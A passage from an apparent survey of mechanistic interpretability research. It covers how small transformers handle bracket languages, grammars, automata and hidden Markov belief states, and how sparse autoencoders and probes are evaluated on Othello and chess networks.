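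With two kinds of brackets and a maximum depth of three, there are 15 possible stacks, so an automaton with one state for each can track them. Several of the studies below use Dyck-(20,10), which has 20 kinds of brackets, a maximum depth of 10 and about ten trillion possible stacks. Without a depth limit, no finite automaton is enough. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives two reasons for the limit: sentences in natural languages nest only a few levels deep, and attention networks of a fixed size can't handle unlimited nesting.

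### Looking up the bracket or cancelling the pairs

A hand-written construction from 2021 solves bounded Dyck languages with two transformer layers. The first layer computes the depth at each position. The second attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the top of the stack. After ( {, for example, the depth is 2, so the second layer attends to {. Researchers call this attention pattern stack-like, and some had seen it in trained networks.

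Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that many other attention patterns work equally well. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, and asked what conditions the second layer's attention must meet for the model to predict perfectly on strings of any length.

Suppose we insert the same matched pair into a string again and again. The correct prediction stays the same. But attention adds up contributions from all the tokens, and the network then rescales the sum to a fixed length. If each pair leaves anything behind in the sum, enough pairs will drown out everything else, including the type of the last open bracket. The contributions of an opening bracket *o* and its partner *c* must therefore cancel:

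exp(*s*(*o*, *q*)) · *v*(*o*) + exp(*s*(*c*, *q*)) · *v*(*c*) = 0

Here *q* is the closing bracket the network has just read, *s* measures how well a token's key matches the query from *q*, and *v* is what the token contributes. For the sum to be zero, the two contributions must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the two attention weights must be the same for every *q*. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also proved the converse, that a network that satisfies the condition can predict perfectly if its other parts are suitable.

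The condition barely constrains the attention pattern. Even uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight, satisfies it. Matched pairs cancel, so if the unclosed brackets are ( {, only the contributions from the round bracket at depth 1 and the curly bracket at depth 2 remain. The MLP can then compute which of the two closes next. In their proof, Wen and colleagues use an MLP with six layers instead of the usual two, so with uniform attention the MLP has to do more of the computation. They also trained networks with uniform attention, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

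Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training favours the stack-like solution. They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two kinds of brackets and a maximum depth of four. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on one test string was 2.20, or 2.27 without information about token positions, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. When the researchers fixed the first layer to output only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24.

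Wen and colleagues also tested networks on longer strings, of 400 to 500 brackets, and found that networks tended to do worse the more they violated the balance condition. Adding a closed block of brackets to the front of a string should not change the predictions for the rest, so they penalized any such change during training. This made the attention more balanced and improved accuracy on long strings.

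They also showed that an attention head that is easy to read can mislead. They trained four-layer networks to copy a bracket string, and accuracy was above 96%. This task requires no knowledge of brackets, and a network can do it without attention because the residual stream already carries each token to the output. Yet in one of the networks, one layer attended to closing brackets and another avoided one kind of bracket, which made both seem to have learned something about the grammar.

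Wen and colleagues use "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component in isolation. They say their results don't rule out working out the full circuit of a particular network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) did so for a very small case, a one-layer network trained on one kind of bracket nested at most two deep. It converted the network into a short program that matched the network's answers on every test.

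### Networks that do look the bracket up

Newer experiments on a harder bracket language did find the stack-like pattern. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on Dyck-(20,10) and on languages with up to 40 kinds of brackets and a depth of 18. At closing brackets, the head in the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. When the researchers blocked this connection in the harder languages, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection instead lowered it by 1.4 points.

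The difference from the 2023 results may come from the number of brackets a network has to tell apart. The cancelling method in the proof by Wen and colleagues gives each kind of bracket at each depth its own direction. Their trained networks needed 8 directions and had 50 dimensions. Dyck-(20,10) would need 200 directions, and Sharma and colleagues' networks had at most 64 dimensions, so looking the bracket up may have been easier to learn than cancelling. One of their networks, trained from another random starting point, was about as accurate but did the lookup in its first layer.

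Sharma and colleagues also found that linear probes could recover the nesting depth, but that removing the probe's directions from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder languages. They conclude that depth is decodable but not used, which goes too far because their probes read the output of the last layer, after the lookup has finished. When they instead removed directions found by probes from the lookup's queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Some of that drop may come from losing unrelated information, since they removed between 8 and 32 dimensions. Still, the result suggests that the lookup uses information that no longer matters afterward.

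### Simplified networks on unfamiliar strings

Researchers often simplify a network to make it easier to interpret, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer networks on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), simplified the keys and queries of the second layer, and ran the simplified networks on several test sets.

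A simplified network that kept only four dimensions made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, where only the kinds of brackets changed. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions did worse, failing in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The strongest directions seem to encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are often enough for easy strings.

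Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the original network seem to generalise better than it does. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token. The simplified network matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The same problem appeared in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Keeping only 16 of one attention head's 64 dimensions preserved 75% of the network's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. The gaps were larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. Friedman and colleagues suggest that gaps might be larger on more "algorithmic" tasks, where a network has to use a particular feature precisely. If so, testing a simplified account on new kinds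 of input is even more important for a network trained on a clean task than for one that relies on many local cues.

### Larger grammars

Brackets are easy to parse because each closing bracket shows what it closes. A context-free grammar generates strings by repeatedly replacing one symbol with several others, and the string may not show which rules produced which parts. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses grammars designed to be hard to parse. Each grammar starts with one symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others, six times, to produce strings of up to 729 symbols. The hardest grammars have only three different symbols at each level below the first, so a short stretch of text usually has several possible parses.

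The standard way to parse such a string is dynamic programming. The parser works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch, then combines neighbouring stretches until they cover the whole string. Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer GPT-2-style networks on strings alone and looked for signs of this method. On the hardest grammar, linear probes on the last layer were 86 to 100% accurate, depending on the level, at identifying the higher-level symbol that had produced each part of the string, compared with 45 to 71% on an untrained network. Attention also tended to link the end of one such part to the end of its neighbour, which is where a dynamic-programming parser would have to look.

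The probes show that the network has the results of a parse. How it computes them is less clear, since a parser can carry out dynamic programming in a huge number of different orders, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that identifying a specific one is difficult. Their own comparisons also weaken the attention evidence. They trained a version whose attention was a fixed average over earlier tokens, so it could not adapt to the boundaries in a particular string. On the hardest grammar, probes recovered the higher-level symbols from this network at least as accurately as from the standard one (93 to 100%), and it also generated better strings. As with the brackets, a network can solve the task using attention that follows the grammar, but it doesn't need to. Allen-Zhu and Li chose regularly layered grammars to get the "cleanest" result, and don't claim that their findings hold for all context-free grammars.

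### Shortcuts through an automaton

A transformer that updated an automaton's state one symbol at a time would need a layer for every symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that far fewer layers are enough. Each symbol acts as a function that maps each state to the next, and a transformer can combine these functions before applying them to a state. It combines neighbouring functions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so a string of 100 symbols takes seven rounds. This kind of parallel circuit might explain Othello-GPT's unfinished boards.

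Some automata need even fewer layers, however long the string is. A single attention layer can count all the 1s in a string at once, and the MLP can then compute whether the count is odd. But a fixed number of layers is probably not enough to track rearrangements of five objects. Proving that it is enough would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to track the states of 19 automata on strings of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, though training was unstable. The networks saw at most a million strings, far too few to memorise the task. But the networks trained to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even made more mistakes when the proportion of 1s differed from training, and accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings. This would be expected if they count the 1s and have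 learned only which of the familiar counts are odd. The LSTM, which updates its state at every symbol, kept perfect accuracy on these tests.

Since the theory allows several incompatible shortcuts, Liu and colleagues did not claim to know which ones their networks had learned. They could interpret only a few simple ones. For instance, in a network that tracked a walker on a line with a wall at each end, some heads attended to the most recent time the walker hit a wall. The walker's position then depends only on the moves since.

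### Two mechanisms from the same data

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some from random weights and some already trained on text, to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. They listed four candidate methods and worked out in advance what patching and probing should show for each, which helped them identify the mechanisms the models learned.

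In the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for a growing number of positions from the start. If a network updated the order one step at a time, the stretch they had to restore would grow by about one position per layer. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs and then pairs of pairs, the stretch would roughly double with each layer. The results fitted the doubling pattern, and they found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. The linear probe results were also consistent with doubling, since the share of positions at which probes could read the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth. The lower layers of such a network mostly store the combined effect of a stretch of rearrangements, so a probe for the current order would find little there.

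Some networks used an additional shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The sign representation also records parity, and a network can compute it by counting the odd rearrangements. In these networks, some early attention heads attended to odd rearrangements, and a probe could read the parity well before it could read the full order. Parity rules out half the possible orders, and the network then works out the rest by combining stretches of the sequence. On sequences longer than those in training, these networks began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. The networks without the shortcut generally did better on longer sequences.

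Sometimes the only difference between networks that learned the two mechanisms was the order of the training data. The GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the parity shortcut when trained from scratch but not when they had already trained on text. Training first on parity alone reliably produced the shortcut, even in Pythia models that would otherwise have avoided it. So a researcher who knows the rules, the architecture and every training example may still have to examine the trained network to learn which mechanism it uses. Li and colleagues stress that their tests check for necessary signs of each method, so passing them is not proof, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

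Parity is only one way to sort the possible orders into classes that a network can track without tracking the full order. Another is to sort them by the position of a single object, which a network can follow through a series of rearrangements while ignoring the other objects. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies such classes, which are cosets like those in the group-multiplication networks, and finds that recurrent networks learn to track them in stages. One of its tasks uses only the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, so tracking parity does not help. A few directions in a recurrent network's state still recorded the coset. When two sequences ended with the same moves, copying the values along those directions from one run to the other before the shared ending also transferred the coset that the network was tracking.

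## Hidden Markov processes: probabilities over hidden states in the activations

Anyone who has read every symbol of a bracket string knows which brackets are open. With other processes, an observer who has seen every token may still be unsure of the state, and a hidden Markov process is the simplest of these. At each step it is in one of a few hidden states, emits a token with probabilities that depend on the state, and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens, so the most they can work out is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Researchers can calculate the whole belief state exactly for a small process, unlike for the poker games of Kamel and colleagues.

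### Updating a belief

One example of a hidden Markov process has two states. State 1 emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and state 2 reverses these probabilities. After each token, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches.

An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 for each state and reads "a". State 1 is four times as likely as state 2 to produce "a", so the probability that the process was in state 1 rises to 0.8. The process may have switched since then, so the new belief for the next token is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for state 1 and 0.26 for state 2. If the observer then reads "b", the weights for the two states are 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148 and 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208. Rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.416 and 0.584, and after a possible switch the belief is 0.43/0.57. The same tokens in the opposite order give 0.57/0.43, so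 the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as their counts.

One formula covers both steps. Let *T*ₓ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that a process in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. If the belief before the token is *b*, the belief after it is

*b*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) *T*ₓ(*i*, *j*) / *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the observer gave to *x*, which makes the new beliefs sum to one.

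Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would represent these beliefs. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each token sequence leads to a point, so the process determines a set of points in the triangle, and the researchers expected to find the same arrangement in the activations.

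### A fractal drawn in advance

Their main test was a three-state process called Mess3. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, then emits the new state's most likely token 85% of the time. Each of the three tokens moves every point of the triangle towards one corner. Repeating these moves in every order produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues could draw the fractal from the process's probabilities alone.

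They trained a four-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a window of ten tokens. They then ran it on every possible input and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression on 64 numbers can produce a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, it still produced the fractal on the other 80%. When they randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

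These controls leave open one alternative, that the network represents only next-token probabilities. A linear probe can't rule this out in Mess3, because the probabilities of the three possible next tokens are an invertible linear function of the belief.

### Different beliefs, same next token

Shai and colleagues needed a process in which different beliefs about the hidden state give the same next-token probabilities. They used the Random-Random-XOR process, a repeating cycle of two random bits and a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where the cycle is and has just read its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but the observer needs the first bit to predict the third. An observer who merged the beliefs that follow a 0 and a 1 would therefore predict the third bit less well.

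The process has 36 distinct belief states. The researchers measured the distance between each pair in the network's mapped activations. The true distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while the distances between their next-token probabilities explained only 31%. So this network distinguished belief states that had the same next-token prediction, whereas inductive bias probes had suggested that Othello models merge boards with the same legal next moves.

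The evidence is less clear than for Mess3. The researchers recovered the full structure only by joining the activations of all layers. The linear map therefore takes at least 256 numbers as input, while the process can produce at most 512 different ten-token sequences. They report the held-out test only for Mess3.

Theory doesn't guarantee the result either. A recurrent network has to keep everything it needs for later predictions in its running state, but a transformer can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

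### Adding corrections

Exact belief updating is sequential because each belief depends on the one before, but attention reads all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this mismatch.

The attention layer starts from the belief an observer would hold before reading anything and adds a separate correction for each token:

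belief ≈ π + Σₛ [*P*(state now | token *s*) − π]

Here π is the starting belief, and each bracket is the change that token *s* would cause if it were the only token the observer had read. In the two-state example, an "a" that has just appeared adds 0.24 to the probability of state 1. An "a" one step earlier adds 0.8 times as much, or 0.19, because the process may have switched states since. An "a" two steps earlier adds 0.15.

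| Tokens read | Exact belief in state 1 | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| a, b | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| b, a | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| a, a | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| a, a, a | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The sum is close to the exact probability when the tokens disagree, but after three "a"s it is above 1, which is impossible. The error arises because each token counts the same in the sum whatever came before it, while in exact updating a third "a" changes little because the observer is already fairly sure.

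The activations after attention formed a fractal that closely matched this formula but differed from the fractal of exact beliefs. The MLP then stretched and compressed it into nearly the exact fractal. In the two-state example, a smooth curve that compresses high values would make much of this correction. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for what the MLP does in Mess3.

The researchers could predict the attention layer's weights in detail. If *x* is the probability of moving to one particular other state, a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3*x* with each step back in the sequence. The attention weights followed this pattern and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that attention copied forward pointed towards the corners of the triangle.

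When *x* is above 1/3, the factor is negative. The process then leaves its state so often that a token seen one step ago counts as evidence against the state that favours it. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicts that a single head will fail. Networks with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and predicted tokens less accurately. Networks with two heads learned the predicted pattern, with one head adding corrections and the other subtracting them. This is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than a good probe score, because the theory predicted where the network would fail.

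The account is incomplete. The formula matches best when a state emits its favoured token between 20% and 60% of the time, but in the original Mess3 process the figure is 85%. For the first two positions in a sequence, the token embeddings point opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers don't know why.

### Recurrent networks and learning in context

The geometry doesn't depend on attention. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found it in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, but the fit was poor in networks with random weights. They also used two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A single quantum bit could generate one of them, and a point in a disc can summarise everything in that process's past that is relevant to predicting its future.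 The trained networks' activations mapped linearly onto that disc. The networks, which are entirely classical, learned the description with the fewest dimensions, and for this process it has the same form as a description of a quantum state.

Belief updating also gives an account of in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it reads more text while its weights stay fixed. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast an ideal observer's uncertainty should fall with each token. In a process that never produces two 1s in a row, uncertainty reaches its final level after one token. In another, where the number of 1s between two 0s is always even, it falls exponentially. The losses of transformers trained on these processes converged to the calculated curves.

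### Beliefs in language models, or recent tokens

A language model has not trained on these processes, so it would have to work out both the process and its current state from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from each of 40 processes. They chose processes that the models learned to predict well, which typically took 5,000 to 10,000 letters. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the correct next-token probabilities did.

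They also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones representing a different belief. The models' predictions shifted to fit the new belief, most reliably when the replacement was made in the last third of the layers. Using a randomly chosen belief instead did not have this effect. However, each belief includes the next-token probabilities, which could account for the shift. Changing only the rest of the belief affected later layers, but it is not known whether it affects predictions further ahead.

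A model could also predict well without a belief state by using only the most recent tokens. On four example processes, the largest Qwen model that Balcells and colleagues tested was about as accurate as a predictor that uses the last 4 to 11 tokens. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that language models do predict from a window of recent tokens. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process, and it attended mostly to a few recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

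Researchers changed the activations of a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters to match what various methods would compute. Changes based on a recent-token predictor moved the model's output more than those based on the other approximate methods. Changes based on the exact belief also worked, so this evidence doesn't rule out belief tracking. The two accounts are also similar, since a linear predictor on recent tokens and the attention layer that Piotrowski and colleagues describe both add a fixed contribution for each token and its distance. They differ in how far back the sum reaches and whether the network then corrects it.

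### What a fitted map can miss

All the probes are linear maps fitted to reproduce the correct beliefs from the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing, and even intervening on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Probes for beliefs are especially prone to this problem because beliefs depend mostly on recent tokens, which activations usually retain in some form. Balcells and colleagues found that probes did surprisingly well even on activations from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one.

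Dai and colleagues found beliefs that a probe could decode but the model apparently did not use. Probes recovered the belief well from the first layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, yet replacing the whole activation vector at the latest position did not change the prediction as expected. However, later layers could still read the old history from earlier positions. OLMo-2-1B is a clearer case, because it predicted the sequences poorly even though a probe could decode the correct beliefs from its activations.

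### More than a handful of states

The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens. A probability distribution over *n* states takes *n* − 1 numbers to specify, and Othello has far more positions than Othello-GPT has dimensions. A network that tracks a process with that many states must therefore compress the distribution.

A transformer can track several hidden processes separately instead of forming one joint belief about them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five processes at once, each with a three-dimensional state, and gave every combination of their outputs its own token. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in ten. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint belief would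 have needed 135. Each process had its own set of directions, roughly perpendicular to those of the others, even in a network with 480 dimensions to spare.

Separate beliefs about each part are exact only if the tokens never link the parts. When the researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones, the networks still settled first on about ten dimensions, although this made their predictions worse, and used more dimensions only later in training. The experiment can't distinguish each process's belief from its next-output probabilities, because the two match one to one. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separate beliefs about agents that influence one another, and finds that these beliefs affect the network's predictions.

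Ordinary text has no known hidden states to compare a network's activations with, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a hidden variable. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions at each token. The active direction usually stayed the same and occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on this text only partly represented the ideal beliefs about the active direction, with an *R*² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same test documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only about 0.08 from learning how the hidden variable moves. The two networks did equally well before the variable's first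 move in a document, when information about how it moves doesn't help.

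## Testing interpretability tools on games and compiled models

When a probe recovers only part of a hidden variable, as with the variable Jerpelea added to text, either the network didn't fully learn it or the probe missed some of it. Researchers can rarely tell which with ordinary text, because they don't know what a perfect tool would find. Games make this easier because, for example, editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its predicted moves, so a tool that finds no board there has missed something the network uses. Researchers therefore also use these networks to score their tools.

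### Sparse autoencoders and the board

A linear probe is trained with labels for the feature it should detect, while an SAE has to find features without labels. In an early test on Othello, from a 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite, an SAE did much worse than linear probes. The probes could detect 180 of the 192 combinations of a square and a state (mine, yours or empty) with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Only nine of the SAE's 1,024 dictionary entries passed this threshold, and all nine detected whether a square was empty, which doesn't require tracking flips. Changing the layer and the SAE's design raised the count to 33. The network was a weaker copy of Othello-GPT that made illegal moves about 5% of the time, but a second group got very similar results with the original.

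Joseph Bloom argued in a comment that the sparsity penalty pushes SAEs away from entries for single squares. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "D3 is mine" and one for "E3 is mine". To rebuild it, an SAE with an entry for each needs two coefficients of 1, a total of 2, while an SAE with one entry for the combination needs a single coefficient of √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours entries such as "D3 and E3 are both mine", even if the network represents the squares separately. Bloom predicted that combinations of entries would classify the board well.

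In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced two measures that separate these possibilities. They trained more than 500 SAEs each on the original Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same size. They then listed 768 yes-or-no facts about the chess board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and 128 about the Othello board.

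Coverage asks whether single entries match single facts. For each fact *g* in the list *G*, it takes the F1 score of the entry *i* that detects the fact best, then averages:

coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(*i*, *g*)

Board reconstruction tests whether the entries together determine the board. On 1,000 games, the researchers identified every entry for which some fact about the board was true at least 95% of the time the entry fired. On another 1,000 games, they marked a fact as true whenever any of its entries fired and computed the F1 score of the resulting board.

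An SAE can do well on reconstruction and badly on coverage. An entry that fires in a quarter of the positions where D3 is mine, and in no others, has an F1 score of 0.4. Four such entries that fire in different positions would reconstruct D3 perfectly, but coverage for D3 would still be 0.4.

| Measure | Best SAE, network with random weights | Best SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
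| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The results fit Bloom's prediction, since few entries match a single square but together they recover most of the board. Part of the coverage gap in Othello comes from how the score is calculated. Cao and colleagues, who used the same scoring suite, point out that it averages over 192 facts although only 128 can score, so no SAE can exceed 0.667. Relative to that limit, 0.52 is about 78%. (The probe's 0.99 is above the limit, so Karvonen and colleagues must have scored probes differently.)

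They also compared four ways of training an SAE. The standard method penalises the total size of the coefficients, which makes them smaller than the best reconstruction requires. A gated SAE computes which entries are active separately from how strong they are. Their own method, *p*-annealing, penalises each coefficient raised to a power *p*, which falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, the penalty on a coefficient of 4 is only 1.3 times the penalty on a coefficient of 1, so the total penalty is close to a count of active entries. The fourth method combines gating with *p*-annealing. SAEs with *p*-annealing covered the board about as well as gated ones, which need 50% more computation per run.

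Researchers normally judge an SAE by how few dictionary entries are active and how well the network still predicts when they replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 entries were equally good by those standards, but the larger ones scored better on the board measures.

### Are squares the right features?

Judging SAEs by these scores assumes that they should find the contents of squares. Karvonen and colleagues read the activations after layer 6, by which point Othello-GPT has already used many neurons to detect whole patterns that make a move legal. An SAE entry for such a pattern would describe something the network uses but add little to coverage. Board reconstruction penalizes such entries less, because a pattern also implies the contents of its squares.

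The scores also depend on the choice of labels. Most of the interpretable entries described pieces relative to the player to move, as the linear probes did, so Karvonen and colleagues used only positions just before White's move. Scoring all positions by black and white would have penalized the SAEs for finding the network's own coding. They acknowledge that their list of facts, especially the strategic facts about chess, reflects what researchers thought to include.

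A high board score is therefore good evidence that an SAE found the board, while a low one is ambiguous. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) prefers SAEs to linear probes on Othello-GPT, even though probes get higher board scores, because it finds that SAEs give a clearer picture of features made up of several parts, while probes mainly find what is useful for classification. Finding other interesting features doesn't make up for a low score, though. Edits along the square directions change the predicted moves, so an SAE without those directions leaves out part of what the network uses.

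Singh and colleagues released a tool that looks up which Othello-GPT neurons respond to a given pattern, so that other researchers can check whether their own methods find patterns and not only squares. But its answers come from fitted decision trees, so they are an interpretation of the network and can be wrong.

### Catching an illegal move

Karvonen and colleagues note that their measures don't show whether SAE features are useful for anything. Cao and colleagues tried using them to detect illegal moves. A move can be illegal because its square is occupied, it traps no enemy discs, or it would be legal only for the opponent. The researchers took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one or a different legal one, and left the later moves unchanged.

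Linear probes trained on labelled moves distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. The researchers then built a detector that uses no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations *z* after layer 5 travel from one move to the next, and compares this distance with the average μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at the same move number in legal games:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,  *g*ₜ = −(*d*ₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

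The score for move *t* is proportional to the difference between the average of *g* over the four steps starting at *t* and its average over the four steps before. It is high when the steps suddenly become shorter than usual. The AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. With the best threshold, the detector caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. The score also depends on the next three moves, so the detector can't stop an illegal move as it happens.

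Cao and colleagues then measured the same distances between the coefficients of eight types of SAE, chosen to have similar numbers of active entries. Several types did better than the raw activations, and the gated SAE did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. That figure is probably a little too high, because they chose the best type using the same 500 games on which they report its score.

They stress that the evidence is only correlational, since they didn't push the activations towards an illegal move to see what happens. The detector may also be partly responding to a game that has stopped making sense, because it reads some of the moves after an illegal replacement, and those moves belong to a game on a different board. The legal replacements control for this, but an illegal move probably disrupts what follows more than a legal one does.

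### Checking the probes

A probe can read the board accurately without showing how the network represents it. Cao and colleagues trained their own version of the tensor product probe, which uses the same state vectors for every square, and it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary linear probe. But the angle between its learned state vectors changed from 131° to 105° between equally accurate training runs. A change elsewhere in the probe can cancel out a change to these vectors, so their angles reveal little about the network. Cao and colleagues instead plotted differences between the probe's scores, which these canceling changes don't affect.

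Garg used a statistical toy task to show that a falling probe score doesn't always mean a worse representation. A transformer received the results of several simulated studies and had to estimate the effect behind them, which required inferring how much the effect varied between studies. On data unlike its training data, a probe's *R*² for an important quantity in this calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Because Garg had designed the process that generated the data, he could calculate the best score that any method could reach from the input. This had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data was less informative. The probe recovered 78% of the possible improvement over a baseline that used only the studies' sampling errors on familiar data and 82% on unfamiliar data, so the network hadn't become worse at using the information available.

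### Tracing circuits through SAE features

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used SAE entries to trace how a small Othello network computes its board. They trained a dictionary on the output of every attention layer and MLP. If the attention weights are held fixed, attention only adds things up, so one can split the strength *w* of an entry in its output into contributions from entries in earlier layers:

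*w* ≈ Σⱼ Σₖ *a*ⱼ *c*ⱼₖ (*e* · *W* *d*ₖ) + constant

Here *a*ⱼ is the attention weight on position *j*, *c*ⱼₖ is the strength of entry *k* at that position, *d*ₖ is that entry's direction, *W* is the head's copying matrix and *e* is the direction that reads off the new entry. With several heads, their contributions add up. MLPs are not linear, so He and colleagues held fixed how far each neuron was switched on and treated the rest as a sum. This takes much less computation than patching every earlier entry in the whole network, and it avoids activations that the network would never produce on its own.

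In one example, an entry in an early MLP marked a disc as just flipped to "mine". Its three largest contributions came from entries for the last three moves, which had placed a white, a black and a white disc in a line. The MLP seems to act as an "and", detecting the flip when all three are present. Across 180 MLP entries, the method's five most important contributors had an average overlap of 0.68 with those from a simpler form of patching, where 1 is complete agreement. The method can fail for neurons that respond when either of two inputs is present, because it may attribute their response to a constant instead of the inputs.

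He and colleagues report that their dictionaries contained every type of feature that probes had found, including the contents of squares, empty squares and legal moves. A dictionary can do this and still miss most squares, so their report is consistent with the result of nine out of 180. They show only selected examples with clean structure, and even in those it is hard to tell whether a circuit is complete, because the rules of Othello don't determine the network's circuit.

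### Writing the mechanism into the weights

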